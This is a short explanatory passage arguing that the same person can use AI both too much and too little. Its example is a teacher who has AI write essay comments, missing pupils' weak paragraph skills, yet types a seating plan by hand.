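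The same person can show signs of using AI both too much and too little. A teacher might have AI write comments on pupils' essays, and so miss that half the class can't build a paragraph, then spend Sunday evening typing a seating plan by hand. The teacher could write the comments and have AI type the seating plan without spending any more time with AI.
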